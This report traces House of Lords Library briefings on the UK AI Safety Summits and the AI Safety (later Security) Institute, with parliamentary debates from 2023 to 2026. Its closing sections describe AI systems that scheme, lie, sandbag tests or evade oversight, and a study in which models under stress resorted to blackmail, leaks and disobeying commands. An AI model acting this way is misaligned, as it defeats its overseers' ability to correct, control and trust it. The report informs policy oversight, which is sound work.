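# House of Lords Library briefings on the AI Safety Summits and the AI Security Institute

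## The Library's role and its briefing before the first summit, July 2023

The House of Lords Library provides research and information to members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the UK Parliament. Its staff write briefings that give peers background before they debate a bill or policy question. Some of these briefings cover two artificial intelligence (AI) initiatives that the UK government began in 2023. One is a series of international summits, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. The other is a state body that tests advanced AI. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

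Most of the material comes from two briefings. The Library published the first on 18 July 2023, when the institute did not exist and the first summit had only been announced. It wrote the second for a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, after all three summits had taken place.

### What the Library does

The Library dates from 1826, but until the middle of the twentieth century it mainly supported the judicial work of the House. *Behind the scenes at the House of Lords Library* (Purvis, 2017) traces the Library's research service to a committee report of March 1977. Matthew Purvis, who ran that service, reported about 45 staff in the whole Library, over 300 briefings in the previous year and 1,698 requests from members for individual research. The Library works only for the Lords, and MPs have a separate library.

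Most House of Lords Library briefings follow the timetable of the House. According to its *Research Briefings* page, the Library publishes a briefing for every major item of business, as well as topical papers. Of fifteen consecutive entries from May and June 2026 in its *Research Briefing* list, seven concern bills, five concern the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, and three are reference lists about Parliament. Shorter pieces appear under the label "In Focus".

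The House of Lords Library aims to provide "impartial, authoritative, politically balanced information", a standard that gives writers little practical guidance. The House of Commons Library, a separate service, is more explicit. Its *Editorial policy* states that authors writing on controversial subjects often include a variety of views without presenting any as their own. The Lords briefing of July 2023 follows much the same method. It attributes nearly every judgement to another person or body, so the reliability of each depends on its source. Purvis describes his researchers as generalists who work to strict deadlines and rely increasingly on blogs and outside specialists. The Lords Library warns that it does not necessarily update a briefing after publication.

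### The briefing of 18 July 2023

Lord Ravensdale, an engineer and crossbencher (a peer outside the parties), had tabled a motion for debate on 24 July. It asked the House to take note of the development of advanced AI, its risks and possible approaches to regulation in the UK and abroad. Such a motion opens a general debate and does not commit the House to anything. The House of Lords Library (2023) structured its briefing, *Artificial intelligence: Development, risks and regulation*, around the terms of the motion.

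The Library told peers that AI had no agreed definition. It defined AI broadly as computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and took definitions of narrower terms from the House of Commons Library. Narrow AI performs one specific task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could take on any intellectual task that a person can, and nobody had achieved it. Machine learning lets a system improve from examples. Deep learning is a form of machine learning inspired by the brain, and it underlies foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models on very large datasets and can adapt them to many uses. The Library also asked ChatGPT to define the forms of AI, printed its six-part answer, and warned that such systems sometimes "hallucinate" false information.

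The House of Lords Library based its account of AI's risks mainly on one Forbes article by the futurist Bernard Marr, from which it took a list of fifteen risks. The list begins with lack of transparency, bias and privacy. Job losses, an arms race and the loss of human connection come later. Existential risk is fifteenth, with a single line about AGI that surpasses human intelligence. The list has no separate entry for loss of control, where people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. The closest is the fourteenth entry, "unintended consequences", which mentions a lack of human oversight.

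The Library did not rank the items, so the space it gave each subject is a better indication of emphasis than their order. Employment has its own section, which includes an estimate by the consultancy PwC that 7% of UK jobs faced a high probability of automation within five years and just under 30% within twenty. PwC nonetheless expected the long-run effect on employment to be broadly neutral. The creative industries also have their own section. The briefing's coverage of extreme risk consists of Marr's one line and, a few pages later, an open letter.

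That letter, from March 2023, carried more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories wanted developers to stop work on "giant" AI systems for at least six months. The House of Lords Library quoted them at length, including their question of whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also listed seven policies from the Future of Life Institute, which coordinated the letter. These included national AI agencies, compulsory outside audits and controls on access to computing power.

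The Library contrasted the letter with the view of BCS, the chartered institute for IT. BCS expected an "asymmetrical pause", in which bad actors would carry on and gain the advantage. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, doubted that every country and company would comply "when the rewards for breaking an embargo are so rich". This objection is serious, but it is about enforcement, and the two sides were closer than the layout of the briefing might suggest. BCS did not deny the danger in anything the Library quoted, and its own programme also included independent audits and the labelling of AI.

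Of the proposals in the briefing, the one that most resembles what the government later built came from former party leaders Sir Tony Blair (Labour) and Lord Hague of Richmond (Conservative). Their joint report of 13 June 2023 called for Sentinel, a national laboratory that would research and test safe AI and become the "brain" for both a UK and an international regulator. They reasoned that controlling AI is still a research problem and will probably remain one, so a regulator needs unusually close access to researchers. They wanted the UK regulator established in the medium term. Until then, they argued, the UK should diverge from EU rules, stay broadly in line with American ones and build a coalition of countries through Sentinel.

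The government ruled out a new AI regulator. Its white paper (a statement of policy, often a step towards legislation) of March 2023 proposed that existing regulators apply five principles, each in its own field: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a means to contest decisions and obtain redress. Teams inside government would monitor risks across the economy. Ministers declined to give the principles legal force through an Act of Parliament "initially", because they feared that rigid requirements would hold back innovation. They expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators later to have due regard to the principles, but said they would not do so if the scheme proved effective without one. The consultation closed on 21 June, and ministers had not published an analysis of the replies when the House of Lords Library wrote its briefing. The briefing contrasted the government's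 approach with the EU's draft AI Act, which sorted systems into four levels of risk and banned those in the highest.

### The debate of 24 July 2023

Lord Ravensdale opened by arguing that a government cannot effectively regulate something it does not adequately understand. According to Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament, he proposed a research organisation modelled on the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk science, and likened it to the Blair–Hague laboratory. He worried that the computing power the government hoped to have by 2026 would let the whole British state train just one model the size of OpenAI's GPT-4, four years after OpenAI had done so. He also asked ministers to put the five principles on a statutory footing soon.

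Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, used his five minutes to talk about human extinction. He quoted a short public statement, hosted by the Center for AI Safety, whose signatories put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Library's briefing had not included it. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, also a Conservative, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, warned against "scaremongering about the future" and described her committee's new inquiry into large language models. Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, dismissed the white paper's scheme as "toothless exhortation" and pointed out that some sectors have no regulator. For Labour, Lord Bassam of Brighton thought the government had been slow to recognise the dangers.

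The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, called the white paper a first step and told the House that the government was "unafraid to take further steps if needed", but he did not promise a bill. He assured Lord Fairfax that the new central teams would monitor existential risks as well as other risks.

Peers drew on the briefing. Lord Bassam cited it twice, once for its example of banks that use AI to spot suspicious transactions and once for its account of the risks. Lord Bilimoria, a crossbencher, never mentioned it but very likely used it. According to Hansard, he listed all fifteen risks in the Library's order, then moved on to the PwC estimate, a warning from the chief executive of Google, the BCS report and the Russell Group's guidance for universities, again in the order in which they appear in the briefing.

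It is less certain that Lord St John of Bletso drew on the briefing. He told the House that general AI "remains a theoretical concept and has not yet been achieved". The same ten words appear in the briefing, in the sample text that ChatGPT wrote, but he gave no source and may have found them elsewhere.

### The summit and the £100mn taskforce

The House of Lords Library mentioned the summit briefly at the end of its account of the white paper. It reported that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a global summit on AI safety for the autumn, but gave no place, dates or agenda. Peers had already heard of the plan on 26 June, when Viscount Camrose mentioned it after Lord Harries of Pentregarth asked about a global agreement on regulation (Hansard, 2023). The Library added a comment by two Guardian journalists, Dan Milmo and Kiran Stacey, who detected a "change of tone" from ministers,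 who had talked mostly about the benefits of AI and were now talking about its risks. In the July debate, Lord Clement-Jones asked when the summit would take place, and Viscount Camrose answered only that it would be that year. Ministers confirmed in a written statement on 19 September that it would be held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023).

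The other passage is harder to defend. The government had set up a Foundation Model Taskforce that spring, and the Library told peers, without naming a source, that the taskforce had £100mn "to develop a British foundational generative AI model akin to ChatGPT", for use in the health service and elsewhere.

Ministers had described the money differently in a UK government press release of 24 April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. They promised to spend it on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", with the first pilots in public services within six months. They wanted "sovereign" national capabilities and wide adoption of safe and reliable models, and gave health care and education as examples. They did not say that the taskforce would build its own model. The mention of sovereign capabilities could suggest that it would,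 though, and the law firm Akin Gump also read it that way in its summary, *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), which refers to models meant to rival ChatGPT.

By July the description was also out of date. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, published on 18 June, had announced that the technology investor Ian Hogarth would chair the taskforce and that safety research before the summit would be a key focus. AI companies had agreed to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The Library's briefing reflected some of this change. Just above the sentence about ChatGPT, it quoted a departmental statement of 7 July that the taskforce would "drive forward critical work on AI safety and research", but it did not reconcile the two accounts.

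Peers in the debate were plainly unsure what the taskforce was for, though none repeated the line about a British ChatGPT. Lord Clement-Jones asked the minister what it was designed to do, and Lord Harries wanted it to have a much clearer remit. According to Hansard, the minister, Viscount Camrose, confirmed £100mn of initial funding and said Hogarth would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He described the taskforce's purpose only as providing "further critical insights" into trustworthy AI.

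Hogarth was more definite on 7 September, the day the taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report (2023), he gave its mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". The government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced of the time. Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. That makes a state-built rival to ChatGPT look unlikely, though the obstacle was not obviously money. The taskforce's budget exceeded the roughly $100 million that Ben Brooks of Stability AI gave as the cost of GPT-4 at the first hearing of the inquiry recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023).

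In their September statement to the UK Parliament, ministers still expected the taskforce to strengthen UK capability in AI and deliver uses in the public sector. They separated these functions from the safety work on 2 November, when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Under the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute kept the safety research and the evaluations, which are systematic tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The work on public-sector uses and national capability stayed with the department. In April, ministers had presented the initial £100mn chiefly as an investment in capability and adoption. They now counted it as funding for AI safety and said that no other country was spending as much.

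Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, explained the change to Baroness Stowell's committee the same day. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) wrote that the institute "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation". Blair and Hague had asked for a laboratory and a regulator in tandem, but the government had set up only something close to the laboratory.

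## The Bletchley and Seoul summits and the new institute, November 2023 to 2024

### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Donelan wrote to the committee on the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments attending had agreed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, the day before. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) names 28 countries and the European Union as participants, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

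The signatories were mainly concerned with frontier AI, in which they included some narrow systems that could cause harm. They expected substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning models that behave in ways nobody wanted. These risks arise partly, they wrote, because nobody fully understands the models' capabilities, which are therefore hard to predict. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

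A week after the declaration, ministers gave the Lords a written statement, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It reports that those at the summit regarded misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing, but held a range of views about which risks should come first. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the declaration.

None of these commitments was legally binding. The countries resolved to cooperate, support a network of research on frontier safety and keep talking, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They qualified several of these commitments with phrases such as "as appropriate" and accepted that national approaches could differ. They set no deadline for any law or test, created no body to check on progress, and gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous model. They said developers of the most powerful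 systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

In the declaration, the countries named safety testing as one way for developers to meet their responsibility, but did not ask them to submit models to anyone. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, overstates this by describing the declaration as calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing.

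At the summit, countries and leading AI companies also agreed a separate plan for outside testing. According to the ministers' statement to the UK Parliament, governments would develop their own evaluations, "depending on their circumstances", and companies would support independent testing of their next models. The plan covered tests before and after release. It had a narrower reach than the declaration, which China had signed. No Chinese company had made a testing agreement with the UK, as Viscount Camrose confirmed on 28 November in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The companies he listed were all American except Mistral AI, which is French.

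Ministers also commissioned a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, to report on the state of the science. The group would summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI without recommending policy.

### The institute as a tester

Ministers wanted the state to test models itself because, as they observed in the paper that launched the institute, most evaluations took place inside the top AI companies and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The government therefore gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public.

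The government expected the first evaluations to cover four areas. Staff would check whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or run a disinformation campaign. They would look for harm to society, such as bias, manipulation and loss of privacy, partly by studying systems already in use. They would attack models' safeguards to find weaknesses. To assess the risk of loss of control, they would test whether a model could deceive its operators, replicate itself autonomously or adapt when people tried to intervene. They might also track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones.

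The institute would not declare any system "safe", even after a good evaluation result, and it would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Ministers acknowledged that evaluators might not discover the limits of what a model could do, and might not be able to show that its safeguards worked. Ministers hoped for an early warning of the most worrying risks.

The institute also depended on companies for access to their models. Companies had promised the taskforce priority access, but in the launch paper ministers promised only to "seek" the same for the institute. A week later, ministers reported that companies at the summit had committed to let the institute test models before release.

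At a hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November, the Bishop of Leeds asked what sanction a business would face if it declined to implement the government's safety suggestions. The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that the business might well be breaking an existing rule, and that if it was not, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate. One of his officials, Lizzie Greenhalgh, gave a better defence, which was that voluntary agreements let the institute get on with its work immediately, whereas legislation takes a while. That is a good argument for starting without a law, but it does not explain how the institute would test a model whose developer had changed its mind. Camrose suspected that binding requirements would "inevitably" come at some point, but he gave no timetable.

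### First reactions in the Lords

Peers had already pressed Viscount Camrose for a law on 14 November. Lord Bassam welcomed the discussions at Bletchley Park, pointed out that the United States and the EU were moving ahead with regulation, and asked the government to commit to a bill. According to Hansard (2023), Camrose answered that ministers opposed only legislation written before anyone fully understood the technology. He had a reason to wait after the summit, since Bengio's report would improve that understanding and evidence-based law could follow "as necessary". He repeated a comparison by Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, who had likened regulating AI now to regulating commercial air travel in 1925.

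Lord Clement-Jones asked Viscount Camrose whether he was embarrassed that the government seemed to give pedicabs in London a higher priority than AI, and Viscount Camrose said he was not. Lord Browne of Ladyton, for Labour, argued that British companies would follow American and European rules anyway so that they could sell in those markets, leaving the UK with "external regulation and none of our own". Viscount Camrose replied that UK regulation should be compatible with other countries' rules, and that data protection, equality and competition law already applied to AI. Neither point really answers Lord Browne's complaint that other governments would be writing the rules.

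Baroness Stowell and her committee, by contrast, thought ministers had become too preoccupied with danger. At the November hearing she put it to Viscount Camrose that the government had moved from emphasising the opportunities of AI, in the March white paper, to "safety first". He called this a false dichotomy, because people will not adopt AI unless they can trust it. When she asked again, he conceded, "I do acknowledge that." He said the tone of the white paper had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, and that so much effort had since gone into the taskforce, the institute and the summit that ministers necessarily talked a lot about safety. He wished they could speak of innovation and safety with equal emphasis.

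The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) on 2 February 2024. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee argued that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted the government to promote the opportunities of AI while dealing with near-term security and social risks. Otherwise, it warned, the UK would lose international influence and come to depend on overseas companies for a critical technology.

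Members called for mandatory safety tests on high-risk, high-impact models, which went further than the voluntary scheme. They thought the immediate danger was that AI would make existing crimes easier, such as cyberattacks and the creation of child abuse images. According to the passages that peers read out in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), the members put the likelihood of existential risk at "non-zero", though not within three years.

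"Narrow" is a harsh description of the institute's remit, since harm to society was one of its four areas of work. The criticism applies better to the government's wider strategy. Baroness Stowell wanted more computing power for researchers and more help for university spin-outs, which a testing body could not provide.

### Lord Holmes's bill and the Library's briefing

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023, three weeks after the summit. It was a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by a member who is not a minister, and few such bills become law. Clause 1 of the text published by the UK Parliament would require the government to create an AI Authority. The authority would make sure that existing regulators took account of AI and followed a consistent approach, and it would look for gaps in their responsibilities.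 The bill would also write principles from the white paper into law and require organisations using AI to have a responsible officer.

The Library published a briefing on the bill on 18 March 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023). Peers held the second reading, the main debate on the principle of a bill, four days later. Lord Clement-Jones called the briefing excellent and read out its observation that the bill would be "a departure from the UK government's current approach". Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* shows that he presented this as a warning and then complained of the white paper's "timidity", so he evidently did not object to the departure.

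The Library's observation was accurate, since ministers had ruled out a new regulator. It was also neutral, so a peer could cite it for or against the bill.

Several speakers in the debate used the institute to point out gaps in government policy. The crossbencher Baroness Kidron quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which had described the government's approach as "all eyes, no hands" because it scanned the horizon for risks without the powers to prevent them. Viscount Chandos, for Labour, thought it incoherent for the prime minister to warn of an existential threat while insisting that no new regulator was needed. According to Hansard's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024), the Conservative Lord Vaizey of Didcot, by contrast, was surprised that ministers had created a stand-alone institute "with such generous funding". He supported their general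 approach, but asked how the institute fitted in with the Alan Turing Institute, the media regulator Ofcom and all the other bodies in the field.

Lord Holmes considered Bletchley a success that had "understandably" concentrated on safety. He wanted Parliament to deal next with the AI already affecting people's lives, such as automated decisions that cause someone to miss out on a job, a loan or a place in the queue for a liver transplant. Baroness Stowell agreed that the official view of AI had become too narrow, and blamed a recent focus on "existential sci-fi scenarios". But she could not support his bill because she did not want an AI authority and feared that heavy rules would entrench the largest companies.

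By this time the argument with the government was largely about timing. Ministers had promised to respond to the white paper consultation by the end of 2023 and did so in February 2024. Lord Young of Cookham read out their conclusion that AI "will ultimately require legislative action in every country" once understanding of the risks had matured. Lord Holmes asked what they expected to know in twelve months that they did not already know.

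His bill reached its third reading, the last stage in the Lords, on 10 May. Lord Leong, for Labour, said there was a consensus that some kind of AI regulation was necessary, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). The bill did not become law.

### Seoul and the change of government

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, on a smaller scale than Bletchley. Rishi Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired an online meeting of heads of government on the first day, and technology ministers met in Seoul on the second. The leaders issued the Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The House of Lords Library later noted that they used it to reaffirm their commitments on safety and back an existing international code of conduct for developers.

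Sixteen companies also made voluntary safety commitments. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* page presented this as a historic first because the companies came from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The group was more international than the mostly American companies Viscount Camrose had listed six months earlier, but its members were no more legally bound.

The agreement on safety institutes is more plausibly the main result. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent for their institutes to cooperate as a network. The UK and the United States had announced institutes at the time of Bletchley, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had since announced plans for their own. The EU expected the office it had set up under its AI Act to play the same role. The UK institute was also to open an office in San Francisco.

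CSIS analysts thought that the idea of a safety institute reached international scale at Seoul. They also saw some merit in the complaint that the hosts had added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda and so diluted what made Bletchley distinctive. Attendance and press coverage were both lower than at Bletchley.

The House of Lords Library probably published no paper on the Bletchley or Seoul summit at the time. When it looked back at the summits in January 2026, it listed no article of its own on either. It referred readers to its July 2023 briefing and recommended papers by the House of Commons Library, Parliament's science office and a Lords committee.

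Labour won the general election of July 2024, and the new government announced in the King's Speech that it would legislate on the most powerful AI models. In the technology press, *Labour unveils AI, cybersecurity goals in King's Speech* (Noone, 2024) linked to Library briefing LLN-2024-0040. So journalists as well as peers were using the Library's work, though the link does not show what peers took from it.

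Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, for the government, told the House on 30 July that the law would place "targeted requirements on a handful of companies", according to Hansard (2024). Baroness Healy of Primrose Hill gave more detail on 21 November, when peers finally debated the committee's report. She said the technology secretary had promised to make the companies' existing agreements legally binding and to turn the institute from a directorate of the department into an arm's-length body, partly independent of ministers. Both changes would have addressed the Bishop of Leeds's concerns.

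Neither had a firm date. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, complained that the technology secretary had said only that a bill would come "next year", and compared the government's announcements to "a trail of breadcrumbs".

The summits had made less of an impression. Baroness Wheatcroft, a crossbencher who had sat on the committee, described the Bletchley Declaration as a positive step, though China's signature made her wonder what would come of it. According to Hansard, she recalled that the delegates had planned to meet again in 2024 and asked the minister to tell the House what had come out of that meeting, "if it ever happened". The Seoul summit had taken place six months earlier.

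Most speakers spoke more about copyright and computing power than about extreme risk. Baroness Stowell told the House that the greatest danger was failing to seize AI's opportunities, although she also wanted better early warning of biological attacks and destructive cyber weapons. Lord Knight of Weymouth, for Labour, agreed with the committee that policy had become too narrow. But he also thought that AI could pose a risk of human extinction, and that this risk needed a regulatory response even if it was not imminent.

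The Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger was the sharpest critic of the committee. He had counted seven paragraphs on existential risk out of 259 in its report, and he objected to a passage in which members hoped that concern about it would decline as understanding grew. He worried more about people losing control of the technology than about its misuse. He had discussed this with Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak freely about the dangers. When he asked for the good news, Hinton replied, "It's a good time to be 76." Lord Strasburger asked what ministers were doing about loss of control, alone and with other countries. Viscount Camrose, now speaking from the opposition benches, welcomed his speech and two others as "a very good corrective", and agreed that the risks were too serious to treat lightly.

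## Paris, the change of name and the Library's account of the three summits, 2025 to January 2026

### The UK's refusal in Paris

Governments next met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its agenda to include innovation and economic opportunity. The closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, has six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, and AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet". One short paragraph covers safety. In it, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention loss of control or the misuse of powerful models.

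Fifty-eight countries, including China, India and France, signed the declaration, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the UK did not. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the UK government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. It did sign other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration, whose vice president, JD Vance, had just told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry.

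Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

The government's explanation fits the document, which never mentions national security and, on governance, mostly refers to work under way elsewhere, such as at the United Nations. People who wanted more on safety also found the text weak. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called a leaked draft vague and "bereft of firm commitments". He also described how organisations hastily arranged their sessions on security threats in hotels around the city. But the UK had hosted the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration, which also had no deadlines and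 no body to check on progress. A wish to stay close to Washington may have played some part, though the evidence for it is mostly the timing.

Peers pressed ministers to say more for five months. The day after the summit, one asked in a written question whether the government would suggest amendments. Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, replied on 26 February with the same point about practical clarity, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. In the Commons, Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, added that the UK had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, according to the same site.

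Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records that on 29 April Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked which words the government had wanted to remove to make the declaration acceptable. Lord Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details" and moved on to the prominence of the AI Security Institute. In the same exchange, Lord Clement-Jones asked how much confidence the refusal could give the House in the government's promised AI bill.

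The Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, tried again on 7 July. According to Parallel Parliament, he told the House that 61 countries had signed. The text on the Canadian site lists 60 signatories, two of which are not countries. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* also gives 61, but counts "countries and regional blocs" together, which may be where his number came from.

Baroness Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, had been answering for the government that day and wrote to him on 24 July. She repeated, almost word for word, the two reasons a spokesperson had given in February. She added that the government still had a clear ambition to legislate on AI, and that any law must fit "within a broader global approach to AI security". She did not identify in the letter any wording the UK had objected to.

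### From safety to security

Three days after the Paris summit closed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He explained the decision on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling through other programmes. He thought the public also expected this of such a body.

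Ministers insisted that little had changed. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". In his statement to both Houses, received in the Lords as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the team had "always focussed on" the priorities. That is not quite right, because when ministers launched the institute in November 2023, they listed bias among the harms to society that it would look for.

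Some of the press, by contrast, overstated the change, since the institute kept most of its remit. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would give up its focus on bias, free speech "and the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. But the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the change, lists six areas of risk. Three concern misuse: cyberattacks, dangerous science and crime. A fourth covers autonomous systems that escape control or do harm without meaningful oversight. The last two are the resilience of society as AI spreads and the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people, so much of the old work on society continued under other headings.

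Kyle did add a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and he also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". That instruction is easier to carry out for open models, which anyone can download. To test a closed model from a Chinese company, for example, the institute would need the developer's consent, and Kyle did not explain how it would get that consent.

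He ended his letter by discussing loss of control over AI. Citing the International AI Safety Report, the review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that the full extent of the risk was unknown, but that the country must not ignore it.

### The briefing on autonomous AI

On 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, brought the same subject to a much larger audience. He said in his annual threat update that MI5 needed to consider future risks from autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who had spoken about extinction in the debate of July 2023, based a question for short debate on those words. Such a question to the government leads to a time-limited debate that ends with a minister's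 reply and no vote. He asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable.

The House of Lords Library wrote *Potential future risks from autonomous AI systems* for the debate scheduled for 8 January 2026. The briefing quoted more of McCallum's speech than Lord Fairfax had, including the caveats. McCallum was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and called himself on the whole a tech optimist. He thought it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, though it might never "mean" to.

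The 2023 briefing had barely mentioned loss of control. The Library later gave the subject a whole paper, drawing mainly on the International AI Safety Report, which distinguishes two ways people could lose control.

Passive loss of control happens when people stop overseeing AI systems properly, and it can happen even if the systems don't resist their operators. AI decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to follow. People may also trust automated decisions too much (automation bias). Competition may push organisations to automate more than they can supervise.

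In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human control. Someone might design it to do so, either to cause harm or to protect the system from interference. It could also happen unintentionally, through misalignment, where an AI system behaves in ways that conflict with what people intend or value. One cause of misalignment is a badly specified goal, which the system pursues in a way the developer never wanted. A misaligned system might scheme, meaning that it finds ways to evade oversight to achieve its goals. It could lie, hide information or sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly in tests so that evaluators underestimate it.

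The Library illustrated misalignment with a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who gave AI models harmless business goals in a fictional company and put them under stress. The models resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. The Library said the setting was hypothetical but did not say how often the models behaved this way, which a peer preparing a speech would have wanted to know.

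The Library was cautious about the likelihood of humans losing control of AI. Citing two publications by Bengio's group, from January and October 2025, it told peers that experts agreed AI systems were "currently not capable of undermining human control". But it added that Bengio's group had found "rudimentary versions" of the abilities needed to undermine oversight in some systems, and that the institute had reported on 18 December that some of the abilities needed to evade control were improving. Experts disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. The damage would depend on the system's powers and objectives, and some experts saw an existential risk if AI gained control of weapons or financial systems.

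This is a fair summary, and a more useful one than peers had in 2023. Its one weak spot is its treatment of superintelligent AI, a hypothetical system that could outcompete people at every cognitive task. The Library wrote only that there was "debate" about whether such a system would threaten human existence. The sceptics' view appears only in a footnote, in the title of an Economist article.

### Its account of the three summits

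The Library covered all three summits in two paragraphs under the heading "AI action summits", although only the Paris meeting had that name. It presented them as one way the UK had adopted principles on loss of control without legislating.

On Bletchley it quoted the declaration's passage on "unintended issues of control" and paraphrased this, reasonably, as loss of control.

The Library gave the wrong number of countries when it wrote that "the 30 countries that attended" the summit had commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The declaration lists 28 countries and the EU. Counting the EU as a country and adding New Zealand, a later signatory, gives 30, so the Library may have taken its figure from the updated list. The error is minor, but peers repeat figures like this in speeches.

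The paragraph on Seoul has a more serious gap. The Library mentioned only the leaders' declaration, leaving out the sixteen companies' voluntary commitments and the agreement to link safety institutes. The companies' commitments bear directly on Lord Fairfax's question about how the government would keep AI development controllable, since without a law they are much of what the government has to rely on. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a RUSI commentary, counted the presentation of safety frameworks by a wider group of companies as one of Seoul's two main advances.

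The Library covered Paris in a single sentence, which said that the current government "did not sign the communique" and that the text had focused mainly on risks to do with inclusivity and sustainability. It did not mention the government's stated complaint that the text was too thin on security. Without that explanation, the sentence suggests that the UK stayed out because it objected to those themes or had lost interest in the summits. The explanation was easy to find, because Baroness Twycross had told Lord Effingham that she would deposit a copy of her letter in the libraries of both Houses.

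### The institute's tasks and its budget

The Library covered the institute more thoroughly. It explained the change of name in the government's words and told peers that the institute now develops ways of reducing risks as well as testing for them. The institute also researches how people can keep AI systems under control and make them behave as intended. A separate government team, the Central AI Risk Function, works with the institute to coordinate work on AI-related risks.

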